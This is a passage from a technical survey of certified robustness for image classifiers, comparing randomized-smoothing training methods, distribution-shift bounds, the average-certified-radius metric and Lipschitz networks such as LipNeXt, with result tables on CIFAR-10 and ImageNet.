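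One of their checks supports NAL. They crafted perturbations on one network and tried them on another, which requires no gradients from the target. These transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones. If NAL's gradients had been useless, the transferred attacks might well have done more. But transferred attacks are often weak, so this result rules out only severe gradient masking. A more convincing test would attack the averaged prediction, as SmoothAdv does, increase the number of noise vectors until accuracy stopped falling, and include an attack that uses only the votes.

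The noise could inflate the results of all the smoothing methods, including SmoothAdv and STN, but at radius 1.0 both score below MadryLab's deterministic network trained at that radius. Only NAL's results are far above independent benchmarks, so its lead needs testing with stronger attacks before anyone relies on it. WRM's curves have a related weakness, because its networks are deterministic by design and easier for PGD to attack than a network that adds noise.

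### The case for judging a population

Yang and colleagues think the worst-case loss over a population measures robustness better than a radius for each image. They point out that a certified label may be wrong, and they also give evidence from MNIST. They attacked networks trained with and without noise, and tested each with and without added noise. The network trained on clean images remained vulnerable even with noise added at test time. They infer that robustness comes mainly from training, and that a certificate based on test-time noise does not account for this.

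The observation is correct, but certified accuracy already reflects it. A network that cannot classify noisy images gets few votes for the right label, so its certified accuracy is low.

They also derive a link between the loss on one image and its label. Let p_B be the runner-up's probability at the original image x₀. Their condition is that the smoothed loss at a perturbed image x is at most

−log Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖x − x₀‖₂/σ).

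For p_B = 0.05, this limit is 1.35 at a distance of σ and 0.45 at 2σ. They consider the condition so strict that the loss on a single image is only weakly related to robustness. The log 2 rule used earlier for WRM is less strict at 2σ. Under this rule, a classifier that returns the label with the highest average probability is correct at x whenever the smoothed cross-entropy is below 0.69. The loss on a single image can therefore show that the classifier is correct throughout the radius, if we can bound the loss below 0.69 everywhere within it.

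In the abstract of the journal version, Yang and colleagues claim more broadly that the population certificate "better describes the empirical performance" of smoothed classifiers than earlier certificates do. The direct evidence is an MNIST plot in which the certificate lies above an estimate of the worst-case test loss. Both curves depend on the penalised search, and the budget on the horizontal axis includes the noise if it follows the published formula. Yang and colleagues compare methods by a different measure, the share of images still classified correctly under a PGD attack with the same radius for every image. They do not report the worst-case loss of SmoothAdv, STN or TRADES, so they never rank the smoothing methods by the measure they recommend.

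## Worst-case losses inside smoothed training

NAL added noise to WRM's penalised search, but on CIFAR-10 it certified no more images than STN, which trains without an adversary. Two later methods, DRF and CAT-RS, also train on a worst-case loss and then certify each image with Cohen's procedure. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead uses noise to bound a classifier's accuracy when the whole data distribution shifts. WRM also gives this kind of guarantee.

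### DRF: a penalty that adjusts during training

SmoothAdv lets the adversary move each training image by up to a fixed radius ε. Wang, Zhou and Liu (2024), in *DRF*, replace this limit with a price on distance and adjust the price so that images move by ε on average. The name stands for "distributional robustness framework". The objective is WRM's with a smoothed loss, and its dual form is

min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ max over x′ of ( E_z[ℓ(θ; x′ + z, y)] − λ‖x′ − x‖₂ ) ] }.

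Here z is Gaussian noise and λ has the role of WRM's γ. WRM and NAL fix the penalty and accept whatever budget results, whereas DRF fixes the budget and learns the penalty:

1. Draw m noise vectors for each training image x.
2. Take T gradient steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction, as in SmoothAdv. After each step, pull the image back by an amount that grows with λ and clip it to valid pixel values.
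3. Update the weights on the average loss over the noisy copies of the perturbed image.
4. Replace λ with λ − ζ(ε − Δ), where Δ is the mean distance that a batch of images moved and ζ is a learning rate.

Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual objective, whose derivative with respect to λ is ε − Δ. If the images moved less than ε on average, λ falls and the adversary can move them further.

Wang and colleagues prove the duality theorem for costs that may be infinite, so it covers the hard-ball cost with which Bui and colleagues recovered PGD training. With that cost, the objective becomes the same as SmoothAdv's.

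The framework also covers consistency training. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add two terms to the ordinary loss on noisy images:

a · E_z[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + z))] + b · H(F̂(x)).

F(x + z) is the network's vector of class probabilities for one noisy copy, F̂(x) is the average over copies, and a and b are weights. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the first term penalises copies whose predictions differ from the average. The entropy H is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the second term discourages average predictions that spread probability across many classes. If every copy gets the same label, p_A is 1 and the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. The method needs only two noise vectors per image and no attack. Combining it with SmoothAdv raised the ACR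 on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.816, and Wang and colleagues use this adversarial version as their second baseline.

The special-case result applies to the framework but not to the algorithm tested in the experiments, which uses the plain ℓ2 distance as its cost. No value of λ turns that cost into a hard ball constraint.

WRM's argument that the search is reliable depends on the curvature of squared distance, so it also doesn't apply to plain distance. Plain distance grows linearly with movement away from the original image, so subtracting it doesn't change the loss's curvature in that direction. In the one-dimensional example used for WRM, with loss z²/2 and a data point at 1, the surrogate was finite for any γ above 0.5. With the cost |z − 1|, it is infinite for every λ.

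DRF's surrogate stays finite in practice because cross-entropy grows more slowly than z²/2 and clipping keeps pixels in range. But the inner search does not move an image whose smoothed loss never rises by more than λ per unit of distance, and for other images it may stop at a local maximum. The search is therefore a heuristic at any λ that lets images move. As with SmoothAdv, the certificates do not depend on it.

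Wang and colleagues tested DRF on MNIST with LeNet and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110. These are the MNIST results, with certified accuracy in percent.

| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.932 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 96.7 | – | – |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv + DRF | 0.933 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 96.9 | – | – |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 0.932 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.8 | – | – |
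| 0.25 | Consistency + DRF | 0.933 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 97.0 | – | – |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 1.688 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 67.6 | – |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv + DRF | 1.693 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 68.2 | – |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 1.692 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 70.3 | – |
| 0.5 | Consistency + DRF | 1.697 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 70.8 | – |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 1.776 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 22.2 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv + DRF | 1.788 | 95.6 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 54.1 | 24.2 |
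| 1.0 | Consistency | 1.818 | 94.2 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 54.6 | 28.0 |
| 1.0 | Consistency + DRF | 1.824 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 84.2 | 54.8 | 28.5 |

DRF raised the ACR in every case, but by at most 0.012, or 0.7%. Certified accuracy rose by at most 0.1 points at radius 0.5, and its largest gain was 2 points, at radius 2.5 with σ = 1.0. Wang and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which these numbers do not support.

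It is also unclear how well the learned penalty works. The ACR fell as the starting value of λ rose from 0.1 to 4, but the starting value should matter little if λ settles at the value matching ε. Training used ζ = 0.02 and about 234 batches per epoch for 90 epochs. If λ is updated after every batch, it would move by about 0.5 in one epoch when the mean distance misses its target by 0.1. Either the updates are less frequent than the pseudocode suggests or the early epochs have a lasting effect. In both cases, the user still has to tune a penalty.

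### CAT-RS: the worst noise for confident images

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, apply a worst-case loss only to images that the network already classifies reliably under noise. Their method, CAT-RS, treats each training image as follows:

1. Classify M = 4 noisy copies and let p̂ be the share with the correct label.
2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, and raise it to 1 if it is 0.
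3. Add up the K smallest cross-entropy losses among the four copies and divide by M.
4. If K = M, also add a weighted worst-case term, max over i and δ* of KL(F(x + δ*), ŷ), where δ* must lie within a small ℓ2 distance of the i-th noise vector.

Jeong and colleagues first train a second network on noisy images and use its class probabilities as the target ŷ. They search for δ* with PGD, then rescale it to match the mean and standard deviation of the original noise.

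The worst-case term always applies when the network labels all four noisy copies correctly, and applies with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%, when it labels three correctly. An image that the network labels correctly on 99% of noisy copies gets the term in about 97% of updates, while an image labeled correctly on 50% gets it in about 17%. For difficult images, step 3 usually drops the copies with the highest losses, so the network does not have to fit copies in which noise may have hidden the object.

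Training needs the search because random noise rarely exposes a weakness in an easy image. If the network mislabels one noisy copy in a thousand, four random copies include a mistake in only 0.4% of updates, yet those rare mistakes limit the radius.

CAT-RS perturbs each noise vector separately and trains on the worst result. WRM's adversary instead perturbs the image, and in SmoothAdv, NAL and DRF a single perturbation has to work across many noise vectors. A real attacker does not control the noise, so the CAT-RS perturbations are a way of finding useful training examples rather than a model of an attack.

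WRM's adversary moves images furthest where the loss is steep, so it usually moves fragile images the most. CAT-RS instead uses its adversary only on images that are already robust and trains on the rest with a less demanding loss.

The table gives the ACR that Jeong and colleagues report.

| Training | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | ImageNet, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
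| Gaussian noise | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.875 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.790 | 1.040 |
| Consistency | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.982 |
| SmoothMix | 0.553 | 0.737 | 0.773 | 1.047 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 1.071 |

CAT-RS leads in every column, but the consistency row appears to be the version without an adversary. Jeong and Shin had already reached 0.816 on CIFAR-10, the same as CAT-RS, by combining consistency with SmoothAdv. That score is almost certainly for σ = 1.0, given SmoothAdv's scores at the other noise levels.

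The ImageNet results, from 500 images, also show that a higher ACR need not mean higher certified accuracy at a particular radius. CAT-RS raised the ACR by 22% over plain noise training, yet both methods certified 38% of images at radius 0.5. The improvement came at larger radii, such as 3.0, where certified accuracy rose from 12% to 20%.

Jeong and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images altered by fog, blur, compression and twelve other corruptions. Average accuracy was 70.1% for CAT-RS, 63.7% for SmoothAdv and 64.4% for plain noise training. These results are evidence of robustness to some natural shifts, but they don't guarantee it.

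### Bounding accuracy under a distribution shift

Kumar and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a classifier that adds noise to its input once and returns the network's label. Let ε limit the average distance that images move, with labels fixed. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, the theorem states that

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε), where ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

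Both accuracies are for single noisy copies. The proof first pairs each original image with the image it moves to, using an optimal transport plan. It then compares the distributions of noisy copies of the two images in a pair at distance d. The chance of a correct label can differ between them by at most their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. For Gaussian noise, the total variation distance equals ψ(d). The last step averages over the pairs. Since ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance, so an adversary gains nothing by moving some images farther than others.

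The table shows the largest possible loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

| σ | Average distance 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 68.3 | 95.4 |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 38.3 | 68.3 |
| 1.0 | 9.9 | 19.7 | 38.3 |

The bound holds for any network and requires no search for a worst case. Certification with 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds for the whole distribution, while Cohen's procedure took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image. Because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, the samples must reuse images, so the 99.9% confidence level applies to the test set rather than the population it was drawn from.

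WRM's bound has a different form:

| | WRM | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | average smooth loss | share of correct labels |
| Budget | average squared distance ρ | average distance ε |
| Bound | at most γρ + mean φ | at least noisy accuracy − ψ(ε) |
| Computation per image | global maximum of a penalised loss | one noisy copy |

With ε = √ρ, the smoothing bound also holds against WRM's adversary. The slope of ψ never exceeds 0.40/σ, so the error rate after the shift is at most the noisy error rate plus 0.40√ρ/σ. This closely resembles the Lipschitz version of WRM's certificate, which is the mean clean loss plus K√ρ. The constant 0.40/σ depends only on the noise level, whereas WRM would have to derive K from the network's weights.

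Kumar and colleagues criticise earlier Wasserstein bounds, including WRM's, for depending on a Lipschitz constant that becomes extremely large in deep networks. The criticism is slightly too broad, because WRM needs a smoothness constant only to prove that its search has found φ.

This simple bound ignores how confident the network is. With σ = 0.5, moving an image by 0.5 can lower a 90% share of correct copies to 61%, a loss of 29 points, but the theorem subtracts 38 points whatever the starting share.

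We can roughly estimate what this means for CIFAR-10 from the published CAT-RS comparison. The certified accuracies of its noise-trained network at σ = 0.5 imply that between about 54% and 77% of single noisy copies get the right label. The guaranteed accuracy at an average distance of 0.5 is then between 16% and 38%. The same network has a certified accuracy of 42.8% when the attacker can move each image by at most 0.5. The WDA++ attack with an average distance of 0.5 left the RobustBench networks with 28% to 57% accuracy, and those figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy.

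Kumar and colleagues compared their certified ℓ2 accuracy with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. They ran a standard ℓ2 attack, kept only the perturbations shorter than a threshold, and varied the threshold to plot accuracy against average distance. The certified accuracy was far above this curve, so the bound is not vacuous. But an undefended network is a weak baseline, and they did not test WRM or adversarial training.

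The bound is more useful when a shift has few degrees of freedom. Kumar and colleagues describe such shifts with a transformation T(x, θ), where θ is a short list of parameters. Setting θ to zero must leave the image unchanged, and applying θ₁ and then θ₂ must equal applying θ₁ + θ₂. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest θ that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does. The classifier adds noise to θ instead of the pixels.

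For colour shifts, θ has three entries. The transformation multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 raised to the matching entry, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red and halve the green before rescaling. The pixels change a lot, but the shift has length only √2 in parameter space. Random changes to three parameters also disturb a classifier much less than noise on 3,072 values.

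They certified ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 against three kinds of shift:

- **Colour.** With Gaussian noise on θ, certified accuracy declines with distance according to the same ψ. With a scheme that picks one colour channel at random, it is 87.1% at every distance.
- **Hue.** Rotating all hues by a random angle makes the noisy images equally likely before and after a hue shift, so certified accuracy does not depend on distance.
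- **Brightness and saturation.** With uniform noise of width a on each parameter and ℓ1 distance, ψ(ε) is min(ε/a, 1).

These guarantees don't cover shifts outside the chosen family. For example, a network certified against colour shifts has no guarantee against blur, because no choice of colour parameters can blur a sharp image.

The theorem can also use accuracy on a shifted distribution to bound accuracy on the original. Kumar and colleagues apply it to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers perturb the images so that a network trained on them fails on clean ones. If the perturbations are small on average, accuracy on held-out perturbed images gives a lower bound on clean accuracy. In their experiment, smoothing brought the two accuracies close together but substantially lowered both.

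### Whether ACR is a fair yardstick

The DRF and CAT-RS papers each present their method as the best available on the basis of ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR. They reviewed 13 smoothing papers from major conferences and found that seven, including the DRF and CAT-RS papers, claimed the best results based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

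The first objection to ACR is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high score. If a classifier always returns the same label, every noisy copy of an image gets that label, so the classifier's radius on images of that class is limited only by the number of samples. For example, with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.1%, this classifier can be compared with one that labels 90% of noisy copies correctly for every image.

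| Noisy copies | ACR, constant label | ACR, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. This matters less on a balanced ten-class dataset, where a constant classifier has an ACR of only 0.38σ at 100,000 copies. But its accuracy doesn't fall as σ rises, so at σ = 2.5 it would have an ACR of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, higher than any trained network in these papers. ACR comparisons are therefore reliable only at the same σ and the same number of samples.

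The more practical objection is that ACR rewards improvements on easy images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that the newer training methods left more CIFAR-10 images with p_A below 0.5 than plain noise training did. They also measured how strongly each kind of image affected the weights. The average gradient for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard images under noise training, 1.00 times under SmoothAdv and 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

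To show how far this bias can go, they built a method that deliberately neglects hard images. Partway through noise training, it discards images with p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, samples the easiest remaining images more often, and searches for noise vectors of the original length that cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10 it discarded 9%, 20% and 42% of the training images at the three noise levels. The table compares its certified accuracy, in percent, with that of other methods.

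| σ | Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian noise | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | – | – |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 57.0 | – | – |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | – | – |
| 0.25 | Easy images | 0.564 | 76.6 | 59.3 | – | – |
| 0.5 | Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
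| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | Easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian noise | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 24.0 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 |
| 1.0 | Easy images | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 |

The easy-image method has the highest ACR at every noise level, although its lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, it achieves 85% to 97% of the ACR gains of the best earlier methods.

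Sun and colleagues also report a stronger noise-training baseline than the CAT-RS paper does, apparently because they used four noisy copies of each image per update. At σ = 0.25, the baseline's ACR rose from 0.424 to 0.486, almost half of the gap to CAT-RS.

The network with the higher ACR can also be the wrong choice for a given purpose. CAT-RS has an ACR of 0.815 at σ = 1.0 and 0.562 at σ = 0.25. At radius 0.5, however, the σ = 1.0 version certifies 37.2% of images, compared with 58.8% for the σ = 0.25 version.

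Wang and colleagues had already argued for ACR because certified accuracy depends on the chosen radius, so it ranks two networks clearly only if one is better at every radius. ACR combines all radii in one number, and it also falls when clean accuracy falls. This is a reasonable argument for using ACR as a summary, but it does not address the complaint about how ACR weights images. Hedayatnia and colleagues still reported ACR in 2025 as a measure of overall robustness, alongside certified accuracy at each radius.

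Sun and colleagues concede that the field has made real progress at large radii. Their own easy-image method certifies more images at those radii, and its certificates are as valid as any others. Neglecting hard images is a poor choice for their example, a face recognition system that must work for everyone, but it may suit a user who needs large radii on as many images as possible.

They recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A, measured with many noisy copies. A formula in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes the connection to ACR explicit:

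ACR = ∫ R(p) Pr(p) dp, from p = 0.5 to 1,

where Pr(p) is the density of p_A over the dataset and R(p) is the certified radius for a given number of samples. Anyone who has the distribution can calculate the ACR, or the certified accuracy at any radius and sample size, without running the network again. For example, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 copies and α = 1% requires a p_A of about 0.81, which the easy-image network reaches on 31.6% of images.

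Sun and colleagues also suggest methods that treat σ as a variable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does this with a network that chooses σ for each image, and it trains that network using Jeong and Shin's consistency terms.

For a fixed sampling budget, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. By that measure, worst-case training still helps on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the best result is 50.0% for plain noise training, 57.0% for SmoothAdv and 58.8% for CAT-RS. At radius 1.0, the results are 23.8%, 33.7% and 38.5%, in the same order.

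## Certified accuracy without sampling: Lipschitz networks

To certify an image, WRM needs a bound on how fast the loss's gradient can change, but its training does not directly keep that bound small. Lipschitz networks have a related bound built in, on how fast the outputs can change, because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This bound holds at every input, so certification requires no sampling or search for the worst perturbation.

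### Reading a radius off the scores

Let F be a network that gives an image one score per class. F is 1-Lipschitz if ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of images, so moving an image by some distance moves the vector of scores by at most that distance. If M is the gap between the two highest scores, the label cannot change within

R = M/√2.

The √2 arises because the smallest change that closes the gap M between the top two scores lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2. This moves the score vector by √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the image must move at least as far. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the radius is M/(L√2), as Brau and colleagues state.

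Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network scores an image 1.9 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.2 for frog. The gap between the top two scores is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9/1.414, or about 0.64. If the image does show a cat, it counts towards certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The calculation uses one forward pass and no random draws, so repeating it gives the same radius, and there is no failure probability to set.

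A large gap cannot certify a radius without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image, which requires a gap of only 0.34.

Randomized smoothing has a similar structure. Salman and colleagues showed that σΦ⁻¹(p) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, where p is the smoothed probability of any one class. This bounds each class separately, so the gap between two classes can close at a rate of 2 instead of √2, and Cohen's formula therefore divides by 2. Smoothing has to estimate p by sampling, while a Lipschitz network computes its scores exactly, apart from rounding.

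### How LipNeXt preserves lengths

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product can be far higher than the true constant. If ten layers can each double the length of some vector, the bound is 1,024, even if no vector is doubled by more than one of them. The bound is much tighter when every layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

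Most earlier methods train unconstrained weights and convert them into orthogonal or nearly orthogonal ones at every step, which takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead keeps the weights orthogonal throughout training. Each update multiplies a weight matrix X by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix (Δᵀ = −Δ) computed from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal after the update.

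Computing the exponential exactly is slow, so LipNeXt uses the first few terms of its power series, such as I + Δ + Δ²/2 for the smallest updates. The error is tiny but accumulates. In two dimensions, an update that rotates vectors by 0.03 radians also stretches them by about one part in ten million, so 10,000 such updates would stretch them by about 0.1%. To correct this, LipNeXt replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

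Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to constrain. A filter that averages two neighbours turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros, so it does not preserve length. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel preserves length only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions, and each of its blocks works as follows:

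1. Add a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell where a feature is.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, with pixels wrapping around at the edges.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

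None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Each LipNeXt block has two square weight matrices, so a model with 32 blocks and 5,792 channels has about 2.1 billion weights in these matrices (2 × 32 × 5,792²). On eight H100 graphics cards, a one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch. BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt's simple operations work in bfloat16, a fast low-precision number format, while BRONet uses Fourier transforms that need higher precision.

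Training requires no attack, because the Lipschitz bound already covers every perturbation. WRM, by contrast, takes 15 gradient steps per image to search for a bad perturbation. The loss used to train the Lipschitz network, EMMA, handicaps the true class so that the network gets a low loss only if that class leads by enough to certify a target radius. According to Brau and colleagues, EMMA applies the large radius mainly to the wrong classes that are close to winning.

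### Certified accuracy on four datasets

Hu and colleagues report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), and at 1.0 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes. All accuracies are in percent. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
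|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
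| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 0.14 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1.0 | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10 without generated data, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radii 0.28 and 0.42, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding generated images, taken from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, a 2024 paper on an earlier Lipschitz network, then raised certified accuracy at 0.42 by 11.6 points. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain requires much more data than the last.

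LipNeXt beats earlier Lipschitz networks in almost every comparison. An exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42 without generated data, where AOL certifies 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, both with much lower clean accuracy than LipNeXt. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters. At radius 0.14, the size of LipNeXt's lead over BRONet depends on whether BRONet uses generated data. BRONet certifies 37.6% without it and 40.7% with it, and the higher figure is only half a point below that of a LipNeXt with more than 20 times as many parameters.

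Scaling still helps on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of the classes at radius 1.0, quadrupling the width of a 32-block network raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The wider network has 16 times as many parameters, so the gain is about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks brought no gain.

### The same radii with smoothing

Papers on Lipschitz networks and papers on randomized smoothing report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different radii. But certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so a method that certifies more images at 0.5 than another does at 0.42 also certifies more at 0.42.

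| Dataset | LipNeXt | Smoothing | Smoothed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no extra data | 45.9% at 0.42 | 58.8% at 0.5 | ResNet-110 trained with CAT-RS |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | 55.8% at 0.42 | 65.5% at 0.5 | diffusion denoiser with a large fine-tuned classifier |
| ImageNet | 41.2% at 0.14 | 56.1% at 0.14 | standard smoothing in the ProxC study |
| ImageNet | 22.4% at 1.0 | 37% at 1.0 | ResNet-50 trained on noisy images |
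| ImageNet | 22.4% at 1.0 | 54.3% at 1.0 | diffusion denoiser with a large pretrained classifier |

Smoothing leads in every row. Model size does not explain this, because ResNet-110 has fewer than 2 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million. Extra data explains part of the last row, but not the 15-point lead of the noise-trained ResNet-50. The smoothing results on ImageNet at 1.0 have sampling errors of about 2 points, too small to matter here.

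At smaller radii, the methods are closer. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 0.14 with extra data, while the best smoothed system in the table certifies 79.3% at 0.25, and so at least that many at 0.14. On Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 35.0% at 0.14, whereas Park and colleagues, using full sampling, certified the correct label at a radius above zero for 28.0% of images. They were testing certification speed, so smoothing can probably do better with a different network.

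LipNeXt's main advantage is that it takes much less computation to certify an image than randomized smoothing does. Park and colleagues estimate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. LipNeXt certifies them in the time it takes to classify them once. A pass through a two-billion-parameter network takes more computation than one through a ResNet-50, but far less than 100,000 times as much.

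### How certain a deterministic certificate is

Smoothing can't reduce the probability of a false certificate to zero, but it can make it very small with moderately more samples. By the formula α^(1/n) for a unanimous vote, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. Hu and colleagues overstate this increase when they call it significant. They also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses.

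The guarantee for a Lipschitz network is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a formally verified certifier, whose proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. An attacker who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray fixes this by separately bounding how much rounding can change the outputs for any input within the radius.

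Software can also underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way to compute a layer's spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. They also single out LipNeXt's use of reduced precision. Rounding in bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%. If rounding let each of the 64 matrix multiplications in a 32-block network stretch lengths by 0.4%, the network's constant could reach 1.29, and the stated radii would be 29% too large. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a certificate meant to hold with certainty has to rule out such an error.

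### A hybrid with randomness inside the network

Some recent work combines Lipschitz networks with randomized smoothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds Lipschitz bounds on the base network to the theory of smoothing. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) put randomness inside the network as well as in the input. Their method, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel streams of Lipschitz-bounded operations. One stream removes high frequencies, one is a convolution with its spectral norm capped at 1, and one uses newly drawn random filters. Each stream then multiplies its features by random factors between 1 and 2.

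HyCAS offers two certificates. The first is Cohen's, with the standard settings. The second averages the scores over the internal randomness and divides the gap between the top two averages by 4, on the basis that the whole network is at most 2-Lipschitz. If that bound holds, the formula is conservative, because the √2 rule would allow division by 2.83.

The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first four rows are from the HyCAS paper and use the better of two noise levels at each radius.

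| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | 43.4% | 23.2% |
| SLL, a Lipschitz network | 49.9% | 24.4% |
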